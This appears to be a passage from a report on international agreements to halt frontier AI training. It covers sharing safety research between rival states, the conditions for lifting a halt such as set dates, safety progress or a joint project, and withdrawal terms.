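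Rendall and colleagues put more hope in sharing safety research than in controlling capability. They doubt that states would accept enough monitoring for a ban, and expect that better methods would eventually defeat one. But no government wants its rival to lose control of an AI system, so each has a reason to share any method that prevents it. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research needs no inspectors, and a state could start immediately on its own. But it could make racing feel safer, and nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence reliably safe, so there may be little to share when it matters most.

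### Starting again after a halt

A government may be more willing to give up a capability if it knows how it could get it back. Few arms treaties offer much guidance on this. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at eight sets of agreements on weapons and the environment. None specified the conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly describe how a dissatisfied member can leave.

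Finke compares several conditions for raising a limit on training. A set date is easy to check, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and companies would spend the wait preparing to resume. Progress in safety research is the most accurate condition, but governments may not agree on when there has been enough. An absence of accidents is weak evidence of safety, because the weaker models allowed during a halt might be safe when stronger ones were not. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could also cause accidents deliberately.

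He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the term by two years or end the agreement. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. The deadline would pressure everyone to agree, but a government that wanted to resume might refuse every proposal and wait.

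Scher and colleagues set no date for lifting the halt. Their possible conditions include a safety field with years of proven success, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. The joint project would thus come after the halt, whereas MacAskill and Belfield would start with one while outsiders kept building their own frontier models. Starting the project after the halt removes the excuse that it must hurry to stay ahead of its rivals, and gives the members time to settle who would control it before there is anything dangerous to seize.

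Finke sees two problems with waiting for a joint project. Governments might decide that the project would be too powerful and never create it, in which case the halt would not end. And if the agreement required a particular country to join, that country could keep the limits in force by staying out. After a halt of several decades, the project would also start with few people who had ever trained a frontier model.
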